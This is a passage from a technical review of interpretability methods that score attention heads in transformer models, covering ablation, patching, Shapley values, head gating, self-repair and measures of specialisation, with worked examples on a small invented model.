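
$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla f \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

H holds the second derivatives of the output measure, so the extra term captures how the gradient changes during the removal. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the gradient estimate. A ratio far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, and a ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In their tests on neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of the whole network. Using the activation function's curvature as the correction gave errors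 above 750 per cent.

In the two-token example, the ratio is 4.9, so the check would flag the estimate. Adding the extra term raises the predicted fall from 0.07 to 0.39, still less than half the true fall. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and correcting each one gives a predicted fall of 0.99. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang cut the error by up to 82 per cent with five steps. They suggest using the gradient for all heads and the correction only for those with a high ratio.

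Gradients can also overestimate patching effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that gradient estimates for the connections between components explained only 27 per cent of the variance in real patching effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which, according to the paper, suggests that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. However, a correlation this weak would give a slope of about a half even if the estimates and the real effects were equally spread, so the slope is better evidence of scatter than of a general bias.

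### Shapley values

Since a head's effect depends on which others are present, one option is to average over every possible set of others. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by adding the heads one at a time in every possible order:

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_{\pi,h} \cup \{h\}) - v(S_{\pi,h})\right]$$

Here n is the number of heads, π is an ordering of the heads, $S_{\pi,h}$ is the set of heads that come before h in π, and v(S) is the model's score when only the heads in S are on. For the invented model, v(S) is the answer's logit when every head outside S is set to zero. Head A never changes the logit, so its value is 0 and we can leave it out of the orderings.

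| Order of switching on | B adds | C adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 0 | 3 | −1.2 |
| C, B, D | 3 | 0 | −1.2 |
| B, D, C | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| D, B, C | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| C, D, B | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D, C, B | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.4 |

The values add up to the logit of 1.8, whereas the four single-removal effects add up to 2.4. D's value is small because D has an effect only when it comes after both of the others. None of the values predicts the effect of removing a head from the full model, since each is an average that includes models missing most of their heads.

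In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) used Shapley values to find heads that harm performance in particular languages in XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads. An exact calculation would need 2<sup>144</sup> evaluations, so they estimated the values by removing heads in randomly sampled orders. They stopped following each order once fewer than half of the heads remained, which biases the values towards the effect of removing a head from a mostly complete model.

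Removing the heads with clearly negative values raised accuracy on a sentence-comparison task from 84.1 to 85.1 per cent in English and from 73.5 to 77.2 per cent in Chinese. For tagging parts of speech in Chinese, removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2 to 62.6 per cent. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3 per cent, so part of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed. Removing heads chosen by the score of Michel and colleagues lowered it to 48.9 per cent. That score selects heads that the model is insensitive to, which excludes harmful heads.

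A Shapley value is only as informative as the quantity it divides up. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes Shapley values for heads from the entropy of the positions they attend to, without removing any head or measuring any output. Its values therefore have little in common with those above.

### Causal head gating

Matched prompts are hard to write for open-ended tasks, because two maths problems rarely share a template. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid them by learning which heads a model can do without on an ordinary dataset. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1 and adjust all the gates by gradient descent, leaving the model's own parameters fixed. The quantity to minimise is

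$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first term rewards gates that make the correct text y more likely after the prompt x. The second term pushes every gate up if λ is positive and down if λ is negative. Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped to keep the second term weak.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ at zero. Starting from those values, they fit the gates twice more, once with an upward push to get $G^+$ and once with a downward push to get $G^-$. A head that stays on despite the downward push is facilitating, with a score of $G^-$. A head that stays off despite the upward push is interfering, with a score of $1-G^+$. A head that follows the push in both directions is irrelevant, with a score of $G^+(1-G^-)$. In the invented model, if the aim is to raise the answer's logit, B and C would be facilitating,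 D interfering and A irrelevant.

The researchers fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ten times for each task. The last two columns give the range over the four models.

| Task | Facilitation score of at least 0.5 | Irrelevance score of at least 0.5 | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
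| Common sense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Maths | 52.6% | 39.0% | 18.3–38.3% | 74–81% |

About a quarter of the heads are facilitating in a typical fit for syntax, but which heads these are varies from fit to fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task, so a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting, since gradient descent may stop at different solutions of similar quality. Either way, a single fit provides little evidence about whether a particular head is irrelevant.

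The scores predicted the effects of removal. The researchers started from the $G^+$ gates and switched heads off one by one. The correct text became less likely without the facilitating heads and more likely without the interfering ones, while removing the irrelevant ones hardly changed its likelihood. Heads that earlier studies had identified by activation patching also had higher facilitation scores than other heads. However, closing a gate is a zero ablation, so the method has the same risk of spoofing.

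A contrastive version looks for gates that preserve performance when a task is posed one way and destroy it when the task is posed another way. Nam and colleagues used word tasks, such as turning singulars into plurals, which a prompt can convey with ten examples or an instruction. They fitted gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. Gates fitted to preserve performance with examples lowered accuracy on plurals from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 per cent to zero with instructions. Gates fitted to preserve performance with instructions separated the two formats less cleanly, because they also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 per cent.

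### Finding heads by removing random subsets

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, reduce the number of runs by removing many heads at once. They switch off a random subset, measure accuracy on a sample of about 100 questions, and repeat with other subsets. Then they solve for the effect of each head:

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \epsilon$$

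Each entry of y is the model's accuracy with one subset of heads removed. The corresponding row of the matrix Φ has a 1 for each head in that subset. The vector x holds the unknown effects of the heads, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model, and ε is the part of the measured accuracy that the other terms don't explain. With 1,024 heads and 100 measurements, there are far more unknowns than equations, so there are infinitely many solutions.

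The method picks one by assuming that only a few heads matter for a task (sparsity). A regression technique called the lasso enforces this by penalising the sum of the effects' absolute values, which sets most of the effects to zero. For k important heads among N, in theory, the number of measurements needed is proportional to k log(N/k). For five heads among 1,024, this expression is about 27, before multiplying by a constant factor.

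Bair and colleagues also assume that effects roughly add up, and treat the remainder as noise. This assumption fails in the invented model. If each head is off in half of the subsets and we ignore the lasso's penalty, the regression estimates that removing B or C lowers the logit by 1.2 and removing D raises it by 0.3. The true single effects are 1.8 and 1.2. B and C still rank highest, which is enough for the method.

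The table compares ways of finding five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The greedy search removes the worst head, tests all the others again, and repeats this until it has removed five. General accuracy is the average over four unrelated benchmarks.

| Method | Evaluations | Change in GSM8K accuracy (points) | Change in general accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
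| Greedy search | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| Each head tested once | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random subsets | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Balanced random subsets | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

Balanced subsets remove each head about equally often. Over three repetitions with 100 evaluations, they lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on average, so the run in the table was better than average. The effect was largest in Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing five heads lowered accuracy by 60.5 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on the general benchmarks.

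The method is better at damaging a capability than at identifying the heads that support it. With 100 evaluations it found a third of the top five heads from the single-head tests, and with 300 it found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for a loss of 35 points, so the rest of the top five matter little and their order is mostly noise.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely disruptive

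A large performance drop after a head is removed supports the claim that the head is necessary, but only under the conditions of the test. *Thinking Sparks!* treats its zero-ablation results as evidence of necessity under complete removal, not as a faithful estimate of what the heads do. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence that a head contributes little, because later components may compensate for its removal.

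"Sufficient" has two meanings in this literature. In denoising, an activation is sufficient if restoring it recovers the behavior while the rest of the model is still running and can use it. In the stricter sense, heads are sufficient only if they work with most or all of the others removed. Head B in the invented model meets the first standard but not the second, since it gives a logit of 0 when every other head is set to zero. Bair and colleagues tested the stricter sense by keeping their task-specific heads and removing most of the others. The models performed poorly, and the researchers describe the heads as necessary but not sufficient.

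Removing a head can also lower performance on a task because it disrupts the model as a whole. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing head 29 of layer 1 lowered scores by 81 points on maths, more than removing the five maths heads together, and by 63 points on programming and 38 on the general benchmarks. On maths problems, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, and on one programming test it returned a function for checking prime numbers whatever the question was. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and filter them out of their lists. They suggest that these heads support functions the model needs for any coherent text. Zero ablation can't distinguish the loss of such functions from spoofing, in which the zeros themselves push later layers into an abnormal state. Comparing several replacement values would be a better test.

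Performance on unrelated tasks is an essential control, but the choice of tasks matters. In the two smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge to chance. Accuracy on MMLU fell to nearly the same level, while the average over three other benchmarks held up. Without the MMLU result, the removal would appear to have erased dangerous knowledge. Bair and colleagues think the head handles a type of multiple-choice question and does not hold the knowledge itself.

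## Why can a head matter more or less than its removal shows?

In the invented model, head C adds 3 to the answer's logit, yet removing C lowers the logit by only 1.8. Head D subtracts 40 per cent of what C writes, or 1.2, and that subtraction disappears when C is removed. Real models show the same kind of gap, so a removal score can rank an important head low. Researchers disagree about whether later components compensate for the missing head or were already counteracting it and stop when it is removed.

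Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap, which they call self-repair, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. C's self-repair is −1.8 − (−3) = 1.2. D has no self-repair because nothing comes after it, so both changes are +1.2. B's self-repair is −1.8 − 0 = −1.8, because C depended on B's output. Rushing and Nanda call negative self-repair in a head with a positive direct effect downstream breakage. The measure sums the responses of all later components, so repair in one can hide breakage in another.

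### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already seen self-repair in the backup name movers of the IOI task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for it in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The study used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts, and recorded every layer's direct effect on the model's top token before and after the replacement.

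In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the same token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Many late MLPs lowered the top token's logit in the normal run, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

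In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that adds 2 to the logit lowers it by only 0.6. The response grew roughly in proportion to the ablated layer's direct effect, and at layer 23 a straight line accounted for 92 per cent of the variance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, makes models learn to compensate for missing parts. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so favor models that can work without them. Their experiment removed all the heads in a layer at once, and a model might compensate less for the loss of a single head.

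### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the model's training data and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Since a head usually has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, they averaged self-repair over the 2 per cent of tokens where that effect was highest.

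Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For a single head in Pythia-410M, repair could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, so the model did better on that token without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation and identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

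One is the final normalisation. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer run in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after the heads of the last layer. Removing one of these heads still often cost less than its direct effect. If S is the normalisation scale in the normal run and S′ the scale after the ablation, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

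Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so S/S′ exceeds 1 and the remaining logit grows, as it did in Oskin's tests. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31, well over a third less than the head's contribution of 0.5.

The kind of ablation affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91 per cent of the selected tokens when ablation used values from other text, 99 per cent when it used the mean, and 100 per cent when it used zero. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason, and also suggest holding the normalisation scale fixed.

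They estimate that the normalisation restores about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent so that extreme cases wouldn't dominate the average. In their summary, they also describe it as a share of the self-repair, although they calculated it by dividing by the direct effect. If self-repair restored 60 per cent of a head's direct effect in total, the normalisation's 30 per cent would be half of the repair.

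The other mechanism is a small set of MLP neurons that reverse part of what a head has written, as D does with C. Removing the head leaves these neurons with less to reverse, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they selected. However, they chose this neuron separately for each token, and other neurons partly cancelled the strongest ones. The strongest neurons also differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

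Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation for backups. Several heads may be able to do the same task. Under this hypothesis, the earliest head does the task and writes a signal that it is complete, and a later head does it if that signal is missing. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. However, they noticed no self-repair for heads that attend to the previous token or for induction heads, which continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and this counts against the hypothesis.

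Self-repair probably doesn't prevent researchers from finding the important heads. A few heads matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out when self-repair greatly reduces their scores. Heads with scores near the cut-off are more likely to be missed.

### Two patching estimates that disagree

Self-repair compares a head's direct effect with its removal effect, but two patching experiments on the same head can also disagree with each other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why. Let Y(s, h) be the model's output when the head's activation comes from prompt h and the rest of the model runs on prompt s, where 1 stands for the original prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. The two estimates are

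$$\text{denoising} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0), \qquad \text{noising} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call these the pure and the natural indirect effect. The interaction term is noising minus denoising:

$$\text{INT} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

A negative value means that the head adds less when the rest of the model has the original prompt. A positive value means that it adds more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

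$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is the difference between the head's two outputs, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything else that reaches the stream at that point, and $\bar{H}$ is the average second derivative of the final output. The interaction is zero if the later layers simply add the two changes. It tends to be small if the prompts are nearly alike.

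On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the head rankings from the two estimates had a correlation of 0.92 when the two names were swapped. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones lowered the correlation to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. The table shows results for some of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using unrelated names over 1,000 prompt pairs. Ranks are in brackets, from most helpful to most harmful.

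| Head | Published role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | 0.31 (5) | 0.18 (15) | −0.13 |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | 0.26 (6) | 0.11 (21) | −0.15 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
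| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |

Four backup heads that behave much like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. The ranks exaggerate the change. Three of the four stay in the top 21, and head 9.0 falls 116 places when its effect moves only from 0.08 to −0.02, because many heads score close to zero. The results for the name movers are more striking. Copying 9.6 into a corrupted run helps more than copying any other head except 9.9, yet removing it from a normal run improves the model's answer.

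Denoising creates a different problem by ranking head 8.6 near the bottom, although noising ranks it first. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 belong to the part of the circuit that detects the repeated name and steers attention away from it. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, none is repeated, so the rest of the model does not use these heads' output.

A negative interaction term is not enough to identify a backup head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three name movers and then measured the noising effect of each backup again. The effects of 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by no more than 0.02, so these heads did not compensate for the missing name movers. The effect of 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, although its interaction term was only −0.07. The effect of 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24, which means the head went from harmful to helpful. The interaction term compares a head with everything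 else at once, so finding the particular heads it depends on requires experiments that remove them together.

Whole groups of heads can switch from helping to hurting in the same way. Removing the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is working, but shift it by 1.08 towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed.

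### Ablation as a dose

Most of these experiments either leave a component alone or replace its output completely. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, vary the replacement in steps. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they called the core, carried 53 to 57 per cent of the difference between the verdicts.

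Suppose a core neuron has activation a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. With m as the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), Ahmad and colleagues set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

The dose λ is +1 in a normal run. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the partner's value. Any replacement value v corresponds to a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, but with the usual ablations the researcher can't choose λ.

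Zero ablation can distort a signal instead of removing it. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. For both statements, later layers then receive a more strongly false signal than the false statement originally produced. Mean ablation is neutral on average but not for each prompt. On the IOI task, it gave name mover 9.6 a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40 per cent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for 9.9.

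At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, where they had shifted the core by the same dose, and recorded the fall in the verdict's lead. They then fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

E is the unit's contribution at dose λ, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A unit with a negative slope, called a counterweight, gives more support as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope, called a relay, passes the signal on.

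Head D only offsets what head C writes. If C writes 3 on one prompt and −3 on its partner, then at dose λ C writes 3λ on the first prompt and D writes −1.2λ. Replacing D's output with its value on the partner prompt, 1.2λ, raises the logit by 2.4λ, so D's contribution is −2.4λ. Its own part is zero and its slope is −2.4.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B behaves similarly. On false statements its line is about −0.10 − 0.73λ, which predicts −0.83 in a normal run and +0.63 when the core has the partner's value. The measured values were −0.72 and +0.61.

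Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at +½ and −½, depending on the model. Most responses levelled off beyond −1, so the linear law holds only between the two natural values.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as a core on the IOI task. Seven of the ten heads they examined in the two layers above followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by 11.2 at −0.13. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded. The third, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers set 10.7 to follow the dose as well. Ahmad and colleagues label 11.6, one of the seven,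 as a backup head, but it is not among the eight backup heads of Wang and colleagues.

From these results, Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later unit already opposes the core in a normal run and that ablation releases this opposition, so compensation is not a reaction to damage. They support this with the model's parameters. A unit's slope tended to be larger when the direction it reads from more closely matched the direction the core writes in, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But a backup that became active only when the core failed would also have to read what the core writes, so the match doesn't show which explanation is right.

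### How much does normalisation explain?

Ahmad and colleagues reject normalisation as an explanation for the responses they measured. Normalisation multiplies a unit's direct contribution by a positive number, so it can't change the contribution's sign, yet the contributions of many units did change sign. For the one neuron they examined in each of three models, the change in scale explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in its contribution.

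This figure and the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda reported measure different things, so they need not conflict. Rushing and Nanda counted how much the entire remaining logit grows when the stream shrinks. Ahmad and colleagues compared two runs at the same dose that differed only in the later unit, so growth in the rest of the logit appeared in both runs and largely cancelled. Their figure covers only the part of that growth that passes through the later unit.

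The interventions also differ. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, but replacing a neuron's activation with its partner's value does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say their audit does not carry over to deletion, where they accept that normalisation has a real effect. A head's removal score can therefore be too low for both reasons at once.

### Standing opposition or a backup that switches on?

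McGrath and colleagues used a toy model to point out that erasure and a true backup can both hide the effect of an ablation. To see how to tell them apart in the invented model, suppose we replace D with a head E that can also find the answer, but writes 1.2 to x only when x is below 1.

| Measurement | With D | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Logit in the normal run | 1.8 | 3 |
| Fall in the logit without C | 1.8 | 1.8 |
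| Self-repair for C | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Output of D or E in the normal run | −1.2 | 0 |
| Output of D or E with C at half strength | −0.6 | 0 |
| Output of D or E without C | 0 | 1.2 |
| Interaction term for C | 0 | −1.2 |

C has the same direct effect, removal effect and self-repair in both versions. The versions differ in the normal run, where D opposes the answer and E is inactive. They also differ when C's output is halved, because D's opposition halves while E remains below its threshold. The last row assumes a corrupted prompt on which neither C nor E can find the answer. In the version with D, the effects are additive and both patching estimates are 1.8. In the version with E, denoising gives 3 and noising gives 1.8, because E can compensate for C only when the rest of the model has the original prompt.

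Ahmad and colleagues give strong evidence that many of their units opposed the correct verdict on the normal run, but weaker evidence about the shape of the response. Their lines run through averages over 478 to 598 pairs of statements in each model. If a unit switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each pair, the average could look like a smooth slope. This is a real possibility because self-repair varied so much between tokens in Rushing and Nanda's tests. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a curve fitted the intermediate doses better than a line did, although the curvature was small.

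Their IOI test used pairs with the two names exchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found little interaction on such prompts, but with unrelated names, the name movers had interaction terms of about −0.4 to −2.3. A response can be linear for one kind of prompt pair and have a different slope for another. The slopes may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

The dose experiments are narrow in other ways. Apart from the IOI test, they cover one task at one token position. Most of the units are single neurons or single directions within a head's output, and Ahmad and colleagues chose them because their output favours or suppresses words for truth and falsehood. A whole head adds up many such directions, so counterweights and relays inside it could cancel each other out.

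A direction can also have a negative slope and still support the correct verdict. One direction written by a head in layer 22 of the Mistral model has an own part of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. Its support is about 0.22 in a normal run and 0.38 when the core has the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, but one could equally call it a backup that grows gradually.

The IOI heads seem to include both kinds. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 work against the correct name in a normal run and favour it once the name movers are removed, which fits the release of standing opposition. Head 10.2 helps slightly in a normal run and six times as much without the name movers, so it looks more like a backup. Lowering the name movers' output in small steps on individual prompts would show whether 10.2 responds in proportion or only past a threshold.

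## Do the profiles show that heads specialise?

When researchers call a head a name mover or a backup, they claim that it has a particular job. A profile can't establish this by itself. It may show that a few heads account for most of the score, but those heads could matter for every task, or for one task in a way that nobody can describe. "Specialised" can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

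| Sense | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few heads have most of the score | Scores for all heads, compared with a baseline that ignores the division into heads |
| Selectivity | A head matters for one task and not for others | The same intervention on several tasks |
| Function | A stated rule predicts what the head does | Tests of where the head reads, what it writes and what its removal changes |

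A head can meet one of these standards and fail the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the head whose removal damaged maths, programming and general benchmarks alike had a very large effect but little selectivity. Conversely, if nine heads each checked a different row of a Sudoku grid, they could all have the same score, and their profile would be flat even though each did a different task.

### Concentration needs a baseline

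One measure of concentration is the Hoyer index. For a list s of n scores, it is

$$\text{Hoyer}(s) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|s\|_1 / \|s\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

where $\|s\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute scores and $\|s\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The index is 0 when all the scores are equal in size and 1 when only one of them differs from zero.

The result depends on which score we use. In the invented model, the index is 0.26 for attention weights, 0.35 for output norms, 0.29 for the effects of removal and 0.70 for direct contributions to the logit. The direct contributions look the most concentrated because head B affects the logit only through C, so its direct contribution is zero. A profile of direct contributions can therefore make a task seem to depend on fewer heads than it does.

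*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured concentration in ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. Its method, CODEC, estimates how much each hidden dimension contributes to the model's top prediction for an image. Roughly, it multiplies the dimension's activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation, averaged over ten steps between a baseline and the real image.

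Each layer's attention has 768 hidden dimensions, 64 per head. Melander and colleagues added up the contributions within each head and calculated the Hoyer index of the 12 totals. They then did the same after assigning the dimensions to groups at random. Contributions were slightly more concentrated among the real heads than among the random groups, but the difference was well within the variation over the dataset. They were much more concentrated among individual dimensions than among heads, so the important dimensions were spread across many heads.

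Without the random groups, a high index would have been hard to interpret. Suppose three of the 768 dimensions make equal contributions and the rest make none. The index for 12 groups is then at least 0.70 however we form the groups, because at most three groups can have a score above zero. So a high index for heads is evidence that the division into heads matters only to the extent that it exceeds the index for random groups.

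Melander and colleagues conclude that the heads are minimally specialised in both their representations and their causal functions. Their test does not establish the conclusion about functions, because twelve heads could contribute equally to a classification while each detects a different feature, and the index would still be 0. The variation over the dataset is also a demanding standard, because a small average difference can be real even when images vary a lot. Melander and colleagues also caution that adding up contributions over all image patches, as they did, may not match how vision transformers organise their computation.

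### Differences within and between layers

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, found much stronger concentration in the language model Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. They wanted to replace most of the heads with linear attention, which needs less compute on long texts but is worse at retrieving exact details, so they needed to know which heads to keep. The model's main task was to find an item hidden in a long text.

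They scored each head by noising, using a corrupted prompt with a different answer, and measured the drop in the correct answer's lead as a share of the difference between the two runs. They held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that other heads could not compensate. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that worked through those already identified.

Of the 448 heads, 29 scored at least 0.01, the threshold for calling a head critical, and 407 scored below 0.005. Tan and colleagues compared heads within each layer using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all heads score the same and close to 1 when one head has the whole score. The coefficient averaged 0.622 across layers and ranged from 0.399 to 0.915.

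If the scores of 16 heads were normally distributed noise around zero, the Gini coefficient of their absolute values would be about 0.39. The average coefficient is well above this, but the least concentrated layer's is not. The coefficient also doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so it can be high in a layer where no head matters. Tan and colleagues say that almost every layer mixes critical and replaceable heads, but they count only ten layers with both a critical head and several replaceable ones.

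Knocking out the few top-ranked heads, about 1 per cent of the total, reduced retrieval accuracy from near-perfect to a small fraction, while knocking out the same number of random heads left it near-perfect. This is good evidence that retrieval depends on a small set of heads, and it agrees with earlier work on retrieval heads.

A further experiment tests differences between heads within a layer more directly. Tan and colleagues kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads, replaced the rest with linear attention and trained the model. They chose which heads to keep in several ways, with scores that combined retrieval and general ability. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

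| Heads that kept ordinary attention | Finding one item, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Finding one item, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, same number in each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 27.9 |
| Highest-scoring, same number in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| Highest-scoring, from the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |

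The first two rows differ only in which heads were kept within each layer. Choosing by score gained 4 points on the shorter texts and on reasoning, but nothing on the longer texts. Letting the number of heads vary between layers added another 7.6 points on the shorter texts and 16.5 on the longer ones. Tan and colleagues argue from these results that designers should choose between the two kinds of attention for each head rather than for each layer. The results support this, but much of the gain on retrieval came from giving some layers more ordinary attention than others. Training after the replacement may also have allowed some heads to take over the functions of others.

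In *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026) found no consistent pattern of head importance across layers in models that classify the rows of a table. They trained a six-layer transformer with eight heads per layer on each of 40 datasets and scored the heads by the gradient method of Michel and colleagues. The important heads were scattered, and their positions changed from one dataset to another. For a dataset of software measurements, layer 3 contained most of the least important heads and also the most important one.

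The scores did identify expendable heads. JadAllah and colleagues removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 heads from each model, starting with the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, or in random order. They tried each order with and without an extra training step that scaled the heads by their importance. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first worked best in 116 of the 160 comparisons, random removal in 33, and highest-scoring first in 11.

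The evidence about layers is weaker. It comes from inspecting heatmaps, and two of the three that JadAllah and colleagues show are from models trained with the extra scaling step, which could have changed where the important heads were. They also describe patterns along the head numbers, although heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. The lack of a layer trend is not evidence against specialisation, since a specialised head could be in any layer.

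### Selectivity needs off-task controls

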